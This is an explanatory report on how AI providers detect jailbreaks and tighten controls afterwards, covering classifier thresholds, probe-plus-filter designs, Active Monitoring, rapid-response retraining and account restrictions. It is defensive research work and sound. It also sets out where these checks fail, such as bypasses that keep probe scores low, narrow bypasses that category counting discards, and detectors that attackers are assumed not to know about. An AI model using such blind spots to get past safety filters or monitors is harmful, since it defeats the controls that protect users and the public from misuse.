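# Automatically Tightening AI Controls After a Detected Bypass: Benefits, Failures and Human Oversight

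## What does it mean to tighten AI controls after a bypass?

A company that runs an AI service, such as a chatbot, builds in safeguards so that the service refuses to help with tasks like making a biological weapon or breaking into someone else's computer. A bypass, commonly called a jailbreak, is an input that gets the service to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent. Tightening controls means changing the running service's safeguards after the company detects a bypass, so that the same input and similar ones stop working. The company can block more requests, retrain the software that screens them, restrict the accounts involved or take the model offline. Some of these measures run automatically, while others require a decision by an engineer or executive.

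Providers plan for such responses because they do not expect to prevent every bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of their release, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed rapid response, in which providers watch for new bypasses and, soon after one is observed, use a few examples of it to update their safeguards.

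A narrow bypass unlocks a single kind of answer, while a universal bypass is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, says the company concentrates on universal bypasses because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new bypass for each exchange has to do more work and gets worse help. That argument would weaken if a single successful input could start a long stretch of autonomous work.

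### The layers of safeguards

The innermost safeguard is training the model to decline harmful requests, which works often but not always. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity bypass tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Even at the higher rate, other safeguards would have to catch about one request in twelve.

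A filter, which providers call a safety classifier, is a separate, smaller AI system that scores requests or answers and blocks those that score as harmful. Researchers measure how well it works by the attack success rate, the share of bypass attempts that obtain the forbidden answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of filters cut this rate from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. The later design works in two stages. A check that needs very little computing power reads signals from inside the main model during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger filter, which looks at the request and the answer together. Since an alarm at the first stage only triggers the stronger filter, the first stage can be oversensitive without users noticing.

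Account controls connect the requests that one customer sends and can limit that customer's access. Providers also analyse their logs after the fact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can assemble a harmful project from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions or accounts. A filter that checks one exchange at a time will miss such a project.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

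A filter scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose a provider's filter scores requests from 0 to 100 and has a threshold of 80. A plain demand for code to break into a neighbour's router scores 97, so the filter blocks it. A network technician's question about how to test the routers in her own office scores 63 and gets through. Then somebody finds a bypass by rewording the request about the neighbour's router so that it scores only 66, and the assistant writes the code.

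That answer is a false negative, meaning the filter let a harmful request through. If the provider lowers the threshold to 60, the filter catches the bypass but also blocks the technician, which is a false positive. Moving a threshold always trades one kind of error for the other, because the filter still scores each request the same way. Retraining changes the scoring, so it can in principle reduce both.

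Even a low error rate can affect many people. Over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 5,000 in every ten million. Refusing or downgrading legitimate requests is called over-blocking, and providers accept some of it deliberately. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also absorbs some bypasses, because a weak one may get an answer to a request within the band without getting near the dangerous material beyond it. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. OpenAI took a similarly conservative approach at the start with GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the model's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models,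 and it acknowledged the friction for harmless users.

### A response in seven steps

Providers describe the parts of a response in different documents and under different names. Together they form a loop of seven steps: detect, confirm, contain, strengthen, alert, review and relax. A response to the router bypass can include all seven.

Suppose its inventor posts it on a forum and forty accounts use it overnight. The filter misses every use. The provider *detects* the bypass the next morning, when its log analysis finds answers containing intrusion code. Peng and colleagues studied a setting where this kind of delay is typical. They assumed that a provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it but not while producing it, since a thorough check may cost too much or take too long, particularly if a person does it.

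To *confirm* the finding, an engineer sends the same input again, gets the same kind of answer, and checks whether the code works and whether weaker models would also have written it. The second check helps determine how strongly to respond. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposes four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can get it. The router bypass would score low on the number of tasks and high on availability, because anyone can read the forum.

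The provider now *contains* the problem with measures it can apply at once. It lowers the threshold for router questions from 80 to 60 and puts the forty accounts under extra checks. These changes stop the bypass, but they also block the technician's question.

Containment gives engineers time to *strengthen* the safeguard itself. They have a language model write many variants of the observed bypass, a technique called proliferation, and retrain the filter on those variants together with harmless requests. Retraining doesn't have to make the filter block more overall. In their best-performing method, Peng and colleagues readjusted the threshold after retraining to keep the filter's original refusal rate. In the invented case, the retrained filter scores the bypass at 91 and the technician's question at 50.

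Someone also has to *alert* the people who need to know. The provider's security team should hear within the first hour, well before the new filter is ready, so this step overlaps with the earlier ones. Alerts can also go outside the company. For example, Anthropic has committed to notifying government counterparts of significant bypasses and to sharing the safeguards it builds in response, so that those counterparts can test them independently.

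In the *review*, a person examines what the emergency measures did. Of the forty accounts, perhaps thirty belonged to people who wanted the code and ten to security researchers and curious forum readers. The reviewer also finds that the lower threshold blocked the technician, among other users. The provider can then *relax* the controls by putting the threshold back to 80 and lifting the checks on those ten accounts, while keeping the retrained filter. When a forum member alters the bypass a week later, the loop starts again.

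### The responses compared

The measures in this example, and the more drastic ones that were unnecessary here, differ in how many people they affect and how easily a provider can reverse them. The speed entries are mostly estimates based on how each measure works, since providers publish few timings.

| Response | Scope | Speed | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | One request | Immediate | Nothing to undo, though the user has lost an answer |
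| Fall back to a weaker model | One request | Immediate | Nothing to undo; the user gets an answer, possibly a poorer one |
| Restrict the account | All requests from one user, or from a whole organisation | Immediate for extra checks; often about a week before loss of access | Easy where limits lapse by themselves, hard where a block is permanent |
| Lower a threshold | Every user whose requests fall into the newly blocked band | Minutes, since one number changes | Easy: restore the old number |
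| Retrain a filter | Every user of the filter | Hours to weeks, including tests | Moderate: a rollback restores the previous version and reopens the gap |
| Withdraw the model | Every user and every purpose | As fast as the provider can cut access | Technically simple, but customers lose the service in the meantime |

Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. It suits requests that may be harmless, because a harmless user still gets an answer, though of lower quality. Lowering the threshold for flagging requests is tempting to automate because it is nearly as quick as blocking a single request and just as easy to undo, but it also affects people who had nothing to do with the bypass.

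Account restrictions vary the most. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, describes a mild first measure, in which OpenAI holds back an answer until an additional check has passed. After what it considers a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier that the customer's product has assigned to the offending end user, and it says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A mistaken block would therefore remain even after the filter that caused it was corrected.

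### What runs by itself and what people start

Blocking and fallback are the clearest cases of automation. Anthropic explains that when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes rerouting flagged requests to a fallback model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead offers the weaker model as a choice when a check takes a long time, and promises that this control will not switch models silently.

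The same help page describes the closest example in these documents to a complete automatic loop. If automated systems flag many of an account's cybersecurity or biology requests as risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on every request from that account to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests about unrelated subjects. The checks stop once the period ends and recent activity no longer meets the criteria, but new risky activity extends them. The system can therefore detect risky activity, add checks and remove them without human involvement. However, it responds to a pattern of suspicious requests, and nobody has to confirm that a bypass took place. A user who objects can write to support or send feedback, though feedback does not immediately lift the checks.

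Human involvement in cutting off access varies. Under OpenAI's guide, an organisation that repeatedly crosses high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue beyond a set time, usually seven days. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the company's specialised cybersecurity models, the company may instead revoke access temporarily while it reviews the activity, and a customer who wants it back before a seven-day period ends can appeal. If the customer supplies a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without such identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access, and the page doesn't mention any human review before that happens.

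OpenAI also tightens the model's own behaviour for some customers. For accounts "assessed as higher risk", OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help, including most requests that could serve either attack or defence. *Path to Astra* does not specify whether a person or a program makes the assessment.

Retraining and withdrawal still begin with people, so far as the documents show. Anthropic staff trained the new filter for Fable 5 in consultation with the US government, and the company had earlier suspended the model for all users after a government order. Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe bypasses as soon as they are confirmed, and a team watches its reporting channels around the clock. It does not specify who confirms a bypass or what the measures are. OpenAI has heavily automated its search for weaknesses.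 It used over 700,000 GPU-hours, a measure of computing time, to look for universal bypasses before it released GPT-5.6, and planned to continue such searches afterwards. OpenAI says it reproduces reported bypasses, mitigates them and tests again, but it does not specify how staff and software divide that work.

Google's approach is harder to classify. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy for severe risks from advanced models, lists safeguards that Google may use, including account moderation, detecting and patching bypasses, and rewarding people who report flaws. It also provides for changing safeguards after release based on monitoring and incidents. The section on these measures does not specify which of them run automatically, how quickly they take effect or when they end. Google's yearly responsibility update (2026) mentions a combination of human expertise, user feedback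 and automated systems, a description broad enough to cover almost any arrangement.

OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and deliberately withholds details that could help attackers, plausibly including exact thresholds. Its three guides to its account checks also omit how many accounts the automatic checks restricted in a month and how many of those restrictions a person later lifted, although these totals would reveal little that helps an attacker.

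## How does a provider find out that a bypass has worked?

A filter's log doesn't show which bypasses the filter missed. In the router example, the log records the reworded bypass and the technician's harmless question as two ordinary requests with similar scores, with no sign that one of them produced working intrusion code. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *JailbreaksOverTime* when they designed a monitor for new bypasses. They considered letting their existing filter choose which conversations to investigate, but the monitor would then have missed whatever the filter had missed.

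A filter can also get worse without anyone noticing. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a filter whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody compares its decisions with correct labels, which may take days or weeks. Piet and colleagues measured a slower decline in a filter they trained on one month of data from 2023 and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of bypasses it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

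To find a bypass that its filter missed, a provider needs something the filter didn't have. It can use more computing power to check the same exchange, test a suspicious conversation again later, compare it with other conversations, or get a report from someone who has seen the bypass work.

### A second, stronger filter

Anthropic's two-stage filters use extra computing power only on suspicious exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the first stage as a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while it writes an answer. For one mid-sized open model, they estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate filter model needs about 8 billion. This makes it practical for a provider to run the probe on all traffic. The probe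 averages its score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

For the second stage, Anthropic built a filter from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and 45% to the filter's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes. On attempted bypasses, their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate filter models. The system also checks the answer as the main model writes it, so it can cut the answer short when a bypass looks harmless in the request and becomes recognisable only once the answer begins.

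The system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the filters scored live traffic without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure includes every flagged query, so some of them may have been real attacks. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version that ran one strong filter on every exchange. Anthropic says the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing use, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of filters.

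Anthropic then had people try to break the system, a practice called red-teaming. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One attack got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and no attack got it to answer all eight.

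This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Red-teamers found five such attacks on the previous two-stage version in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7, so chance could easily explain the difference. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had found no universal bypass of the previous version either. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

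The design also misses bypasses that keep the probe's score low, just as a single filter would, because about 94.5% of traffic never reaches the second filter. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal signals than its output. If some succeed, the provider has to find their bypasses afterwards.

### Retesting suspicious conversations

After the exchange, a provider has more time and can examine the complete answer. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its safeguards for Fable 5, alongside filters, access controls and model training, but gives no details of the procedure. Piet and colleagues published a full procedure called Active Monitoring. A universal bypass works for many forbidden requests, so a provider can recognise one by trying it on other forbidden requests, even if its wording is unfamiliar.

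An automatic moderation tool first checks the answer. If the answer is harmless, the procedure stops, which removes most traffic and keeps the cost down. Otherwise, a language model replaces the forbidden request in the input with a placeholder, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The system then fills the placeholder with ten other forbidden requests in turn, each from a different category of harm, and sends the results to a small language model. If the answers cover at least five categories, the system labels the original input a universal bypass.

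Counting categories rather than harmful answers prevents a long input written for a single purpose from being counted as a general bypass. Such an input may produce the same harmful answer whatever goes into the placeholder, which gives ten harmful answers but only one category, so the procedure discards it. It would also discard the router bypass, which works for a single task. A provider that wants to find narrow bypasses therefore needs another method.

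Piet and colleagues tested Active Monitoring on about 3,900 bypass attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023. It missed 4.1% of the bypasses that had obtained a harmful answer, while raising false alarms on 1% of harmless requests. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1% as the share caught. Active Monitoring caught only 81.5% of attempts when failed ones were included, but a provider looking for successful bypasses can mostly ignore those.

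At the same false positive rate, a filter that the researchers retrained every week on its own labels missed 0.2%. But Active Monitoring did better on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers generated bypasses with two automated methods absent from the data. Among the bypasses that obtained harmful answers, the retrained filter caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other, while Active Monitoring caught 51% and 79%.

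The researchers consider Active Monitoring better suited to alerting human analysts than to retraining a filter automatically, because it produces false positives. An analyst can dismiss a false alert, but automatic retraining would use it as a training example. The test setting was also fairly easy, since the data contain only universal bypasses that people wrote as single messages, and the researchers assume that attackers don't know about the detector. The method also depends on the moderation tool in its first step, and a general tool may not recognise specialised material such as intrusion code.

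### Why most alarms are false

At its best, the retrained filter caught 99.7% of bypasses and flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Suppose a provider runs a filter with those rates on a service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are bypasses that would otherwise succeed. The filter would catch nearly all 100, but it would also flag about 10,000 of the other requests. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

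The same error rates look excellent in the benchmark, where about one request in six is a bypass and the filter would raise roughly 3,890 correct alarms and 20 false ones. A real service has far more harmless requests for each bypass, so false alarms outnumber correct ones. Catching the last 0.3% of bypasses would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001%. The figure of 100 bypasses a day is invented. If the true number were 10, only one alarm in a thousand would be real at the 0.1% rate.

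A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the provider runs each flagged request through another detector with the error rates of Active Monitoring, and the two detectors' errors are independent. About 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, along with 96 of the real ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the result would be worse, because some harmless requests trigger almost any detector. Piet and colleagues found, for example, that words like "wound" and "abuse" set off their moderation tool. Anthropic's probe and second filter are useful together partly because their results differ relatively often.

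The harm from false alarms depends on what they trigger. A large provider can easily run ten thousand automatic rechecks a day. But if each alarm restricted an account, the provider could restrict thousands of legitimate users every day. If each alarm went to a person, reviewers would spend 99% of their time on harmless conversations.

### Alarms with a controlled error rate

A provider can also start from the number of false alarms it is willing to accept and work back to a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple way to do this. Their monitor watches a safety score while the model writes and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the provider collects conversations that people have already labelled as harmless, tries different thresholds on them and counts the false alarms.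 It then picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(false alarms + 1) / (labelled conversations + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

The added 1s correct for the sample's limited size. This rule keeps the false alarm rate on new conversations within the limit on average, provided that those conversations resemble the labelled ones.

Under the same formula, a stricter limit requires more labelled conversations. Even if none of them sets off a false alarm, the provider needs at least 999 to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 99,999 to guarantee the 0.001% from the example above. The lowest limit that Schirmer and colleagues report is 5%, which would allow 500,000 false alarms in ten million conversations. Their experiments therefore support the method but don't show how many bypasses it would still catch at the rates a large service needs.

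In the tests on harmful conversations, false alarms stayed within the limits. Detection depended on the filter that supplied the score. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers with a filter trained for the same kind of data. With Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter, it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in a set of red-teaming dialogues.

A new bypass doesn't invalidate the limit on false alarms, because that limit depends only on harmless traffic. A limit on missed bypasses is harder to guarantee, because the provider would need labelled examples that resemble bypasses nobody has invented yet.

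Leong's monitor compares a filter's most recent scores, for example the last hundred, with a reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In his experiments, it detected 87% of the changes he introduced, after about 40 requests on average, while staying quiet on matching streams without a change. But harmless traffic changes too, and on more varied production traffic false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless he recalibrated the monitor on representative data. The changes it detected were also large, because most replaced harmless requests with harmful ones, whereas a hundred bypasses among ten million requests would barely change the distribution.

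*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of whether a stream made up entirely of attack attempts uses a technique the provider hasn't seen before. For each attempt, the detector measures how unusual the main model's internal signals are compared with examples of each known technique. It averages these scores over the last ten attempts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching technique fits poorly three times in a row. An attacker who switches from one known technique to another will therefore rarely set it off.

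The detector raised no false alarms on 1,835 streams that each used a single known technique, and flagged 46% of switches to a new one. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream flagged 65%, also with no false alarms on the single-technique streams. Both were less reliable when the new technique resembled a known one. The researchers then replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and added each detector to two existing filters. Assuming that stricter review would have stopped every attempt sent to it, the detectors raised the share of successful attacks intercepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. With one of the filters, the share rose from 39.7% to between 47.1% and 49.7%.

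The streams contain no ordinary users, so the absence of false alarms doesn't show how often the detector would wrongly flag them. Before using such a detector, a provider would have to separate the attack attempts from everything else, and most of what it collected might again be harmless. The detector would be most useful later, for alerting engineers that the attacks they already see have changed.

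### Patterns across accounts and the data they require

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single conversation. Each of the forty accounts that used the router bypass sent one request that looked ordinary. Together the requests were suspicious, because they were nearly identical, they arrived overnight, and many came from people who had never asked about routers. The provider can notice this pattern only if it still has the conversations.

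Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes this argument for storing data to detect misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. Stored data also helps a provider detect the use of a company's stolen login details, because the provider has to know how an account is normally used to notice a change.

Since the release of Fable 5, Anthropic has kept customer data for 30 days. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the rule covers all business traffic on Anthropic's most capable class of models, including traffic through other companies' platforms, and that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data. The company expects the data to help reduce false positives. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a separate Anthropic document explains when the company keeps data longer. Anthropic's *Statement on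 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that retention has "real costs for us with customers" but defends it as a way to research bypasses and stop successful attacks quickly. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model under these terms.

Anthropic proposes letting customers hold the data. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that the arrangement is meant to protect privacy as well as storing nothing would, while letting Anthropic police misuse. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them without an Anthropic employee seeing the conversations.

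The arrangement suits a bank that worries about stolen passwords or a dishonest employee. Its ability to detect a new bypass is less clear. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the automated systems can compare activity across customers, which they would need to do if an attacker spread a project over accounts at several companies. It also does not explain how engineers would get an example of a new bypass to retrain a filter on if only the customer's employees see the conversation.

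Anthropic plans to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. By Anthropic's reasoning, the company can't reliably detect misuse that those accounts spread over many sessions.

### Reports from outside

Providers also learn of bypasses from people who find them. A report by researchers at Amazon revealed the bypass that preceded Fable 5's suspension. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that security researchers use to report flaws to companies.

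Unlike an alarm, a good report includes an input that engineers can run themselves. They can usually tell quickly whether the bypass works, so the main task is to decide how urgent it is. Anthropic's draft severity scale has five levels, from 0 (informative only) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets a 0 without further scoring. For other bypasses, scores on four criteria set a minimum level. Staff can raise it, for example when no fix is available soon, but they can't lower it.

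Reports are an unreliable way to discover an ongoing attack, because someone who wants to use a bypass has a strong reason to keep it secret. Some reports will be mistaken, and an attacker could submit misleading ones. Even a correct report shows only that a bypass is possible. To find out whether anyone has used it, the provider has to search its stored conversations for the same technique. Under a 30-day retention rule, it will usually find no trace of a bypass that attackers stopped using two months ago.

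## How can a filter be strengthened from a few examples?

Once an engineer has confirmed a bypass, the provider has at least one input that gets past the filter, but often only a handful. The provider can lower the filter's threshold until these inputs score above it, or retrain the filter to score them higher.

A lower threshold trades missed bypasses for false positives. Retraining changes the scores themselves, and its results depend on the training data. Suppose an engineer tests several options on 100 variants of the router bypass and 10,000 harmless questions about networks, with these invented results:

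| Filter | Threshold | Bypasses missed, of 100 | Harmless questions blocked, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| Original | 60 | 10 | 400 |
| Retrained on bypasses and harmless questions | 80 | 4 | 15 |
| Retrained on bypasses alone | 80 | 2 | 900 |

The filter in the last row was trained without any harmless questions about routers, so it began to treat the subject itself as a sign of an attack. Retraining can reduce both errors, but only with suitable training data.

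Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, measured an improvement of this kind in a commercial filter from Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen. The filter had no training on requests for help with gambling, and it caught 42.6% of the harmful requests on that subject while blocking 17.8% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 98.9% and blocked 1.5%. For requests written in the style of one bypass technique, the original filter caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. Retraining cut the second figure to 1.7% and left detection at 97.7%. A new threshold could have improved only one figure in each pair, because it would have raised or lowered both together.

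### One example and a thousand variants

In November 2024, Peng and colleagues published RapidResponseBench, a benchmark for testing rapid response. It contains six families of attack, each with an altered version that represents an attacker's attempt to get around the updated defence. The researchers applied every family to 100 forbidden requests. They used different requests for training, for testing the original attacks and for testing the altered ones, so a filter couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

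They defended three models, GPT-4o and the smaller open models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The filter for each was a version of Llama Guard that checked each request before it reached the main model. They gave the defence a few successful attacks from each family, let it adapt and measured the attack success rate again.

All five methods the researchers compared begin with proliferation, in which a language model receives an observed bypass and a forbidden request on another subject. The model summarises the strategy behind the bypass, then writes a new input that applies that strategy to the request. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per family of bypasses and combined the results with harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

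The most successful method was fine-tuning, which means continuing a filter's training on new data. For each model, the researchers combined the roughly 5,000 to 6,000 bypasses and variants they had with an equal number of harmless requests, then trained the filter on this set in a single pass. To reduce the computation needed, they trained only a small number of added parameters and left the rest of the filter unchanged. Finally, they adjusted the threshold so that the system refused the same share of requests as before.

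Another method trains a much simpler classifier. An existing model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, then learns to distinguish bypasses from harmless requests using these embeddings. The researchers gave each harmless request five times the weight of a bypass to discourage false positives.

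In a third method, a language model writes a search pattern, such as a combination of words in a certain order, for each bypass and variant. A program checks that the pattern matches the bypass and doesn't match any of a fixed set of harmless requests. If the pattern fails, the language model gets an explanation and tries again, up to five times. The service then blocks any request that matches a pattern that passed.

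The remaining two methods leave the filter's parameters unchanged. One looks up the five known bypasses or variants most similar to each incoming request and adds them to the filter's instructions as examples. The other adds a short reminder to the user's request before the main model reads it. A language model drafts each reminder for a known bypass and revises it until the main model refuses the bypass but still answers a harmless request. For each new request, the system picks a stored reminder by similarity.

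With a single example from each family, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same attacks and by 93.6% on altered ones, averaged over the three models. These reductions are relative, so an attack that worked half the time before the update would then work about once in 500 attempts, and its altered version about once in 31. Search patterns cut the success rate on the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than fine-tuning did, as one would expect from a method that matches particular strings of text.

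The variants account for much of the success of fine-tuning. Without them, the average attack success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%. With all 1,000 attempts per family to generate variants, it fell to about 1.3%. In the runs without variants, the researchers repeated the observed examples until the training set was just as large, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. More variants also roughly halved attack success rates against the methods based on embeddings and search patterns. The reminders did better than fine-tuning without variants, but they gained so little from variants that they ended up behind it.

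The choice of model for writing the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest to the strongest model lowered the attack success rate under fine-tuning by about 40%, although some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. It hardly affected the other methods. A provider with a fixed budget would therefore probably gain more from extra variants than from a better model to write them, at least on attacks like these.

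Many of the variants were also poor. In one published example, the model was supposed to adapt a bypass to a request about explosives but instead wrote a question about building a community warning device from household items. If nobody removes such a variant, the filter learns to treat a harmless request as an attack. And if somebody wrongly confirms a harmless request as a bypass in the first place, proliferation could turn that mistake into a thousand wrong training examples.

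#### Effects on harmless requests

All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat requests, which Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. Fine-tuning increased them least. The researchers conclude that the filter had learned to tell bypasses from other requests rather than simply becoming stricter.

This result is probably too favourable, for a reason they partly acknowledge. The harmless training examples came from WildChat, which the filter most likely hadn't encountered before. Fine-tuning therefore also taught it what ordinary WildChat requests look like, which would reduce false positives on WildChat regardless of the effect on other requests. Two moderation tools had also removed inappropriate content from the collection, so it should contain relatively few borderline requests. The technician's question about testing her own routers is the kind of request most at risk after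 an update, and a test on WildChat is weak evidence of how the filter would handle it.

#### What the benchmark assumes

Peng and colleagues assume that successful bypasses will later be detected. In their experiment, a language model judged which inputs had produced harmful answers, and the researchers treated its judgements as correct. A real provider may miss the first hundred uses of a bypass or never find it, and until it detects a use, it has no example from which to make variants.

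The altered attacks were also fixed in advance. They represent changes an attacker might make, but nobody searched the retrained filter for weaknesses to attack. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the response method may be able to exploit its particular features. The 93.6% figure is evidence that a filter can generalise beyond the examples it has received, but it is much weaker evidence of how long the update would hold against someone who keeps trying.

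### Retraining on the filter's own labels

Rapid response starts when somebody identifies a bypass. Self-training skips this step by having the filter label recent traffic and learn from its own labels. This can work when bypasses change slowly, because learning from one version helps the filter recognize the next. Suppose a filter has learned one version of a bypass, and a slightly different version scores 88, high enough for the filter to label it a bypass. Retraining on that label raises the scores of similar inputs, so a further modification that would have scored 70 under the old filter may now score 90.

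The same process makes the filter worse at catching a completely new bypass. If the bypass scores 12, the filter labels it harmless and learns to be more confident that such inputs are harmless.

Piet and colleagues tested self-training on the same ten months of data from 2023 that they used for Active Monitoring. To imitate the spread of bypasses, they used archived copies of a website where people posted bypasses and voted on them. They drew ten uses per day from a set of 76 bypasses. Half of the draws favoured the bypasses with the most votes, as a novice might, and half favoured those whose votes were rising fastest, as an experienced user might. This produced 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 bypass attempts, each with a forbidden request attached. Most of the others came from online platforms, and the researchers checked their labels by hand.

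People labelled the first month of data, and the researchers trained a filter on it by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Each week after that, the current filter labelled all of that week's requests, the researchers added them to the training data, and they trained a new filter on everything collected so far. The new filter then handled the following week's requests.

With the threshold set to allow 0.1% false positives, the self-trained filter caught 99.7% of bypasses, while a filter left unchanged after the first month caught 95.8%. A third filter, retrained every week on correct labels, also caught 99.7%, so human labels for the other nine months would have brought no measurable improvement. The self-trained filter's advantage over the unchanged filter grew with time, and in the last month the unchanged filter caught only 94.5%.

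The reuse of 76 texts across 3,000 attempts helps explain this result, because a text the filter has learned will appear again with a different request attached. Popular bypasses spread this way, so the test is realistic for them, but it is less informative about attackers who write a new text for each attempt. As with Active Monitoring, the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

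#### When self-training weakens

Self-training helped much less when its starting point or training data was poorer. The table compares the share of bypasses that Piet and colleagues' self-trained and fixed filters caught under different conditions.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | False positive rate | Self-trained filter | Fixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly, all data | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.8% |
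| One month | Weekly, all data | 1% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| One month | Weekly, most uncertain half | 1% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| One week | Weekly, all data | 1% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| One week | Weekly, all data | 0.3% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| One week | Monthly, all data | 0.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

With only one week of initial human labels, the self-trained filter couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3% it still improved on the fixed filter, but monthly retraining removed nearly all of that advantage. With a full month of initial labels, a filter retrained monthly did as well on the last month of data as one retrained weekly. The loss therefore came from combining few initial labels with long gaps between retraining, which gave the filter more time to fall behind before it labelled new data.

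Training the filter only on the cases it was most uncertain about can save computing power, but it reduced detection from 99.8% to 97.8% when the most uncertain half was used, and to 96.8% when the most uncertain tenth was used. Although these cases should be the most informative, they are also the ones the filter is most likely to label wrongly.

The researchers ran each of these variations only once, and the uncertainty on the fixed filter's result was about two percentage points. A difference such as 97.8% against 98.0% therefore doesn't establish that self-training did harm, but it does indicate that the benefit had gone. Correct labels kept detection at 99.8% in both one-week comparisons at the 0.3% rate, which suggests that the benefit was lost because of the filter's labels and not a lack of data.

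The results also depend on how much of the model is trained. When the researchers trained only a final classification layer and left the rest of the model fixed, self-training lowered detection from 96.4% to 95.6%, while training on correct labels raised it to 99.9%. A provider that switches to a cheaper filter therefore can't assume that self-training will still work.

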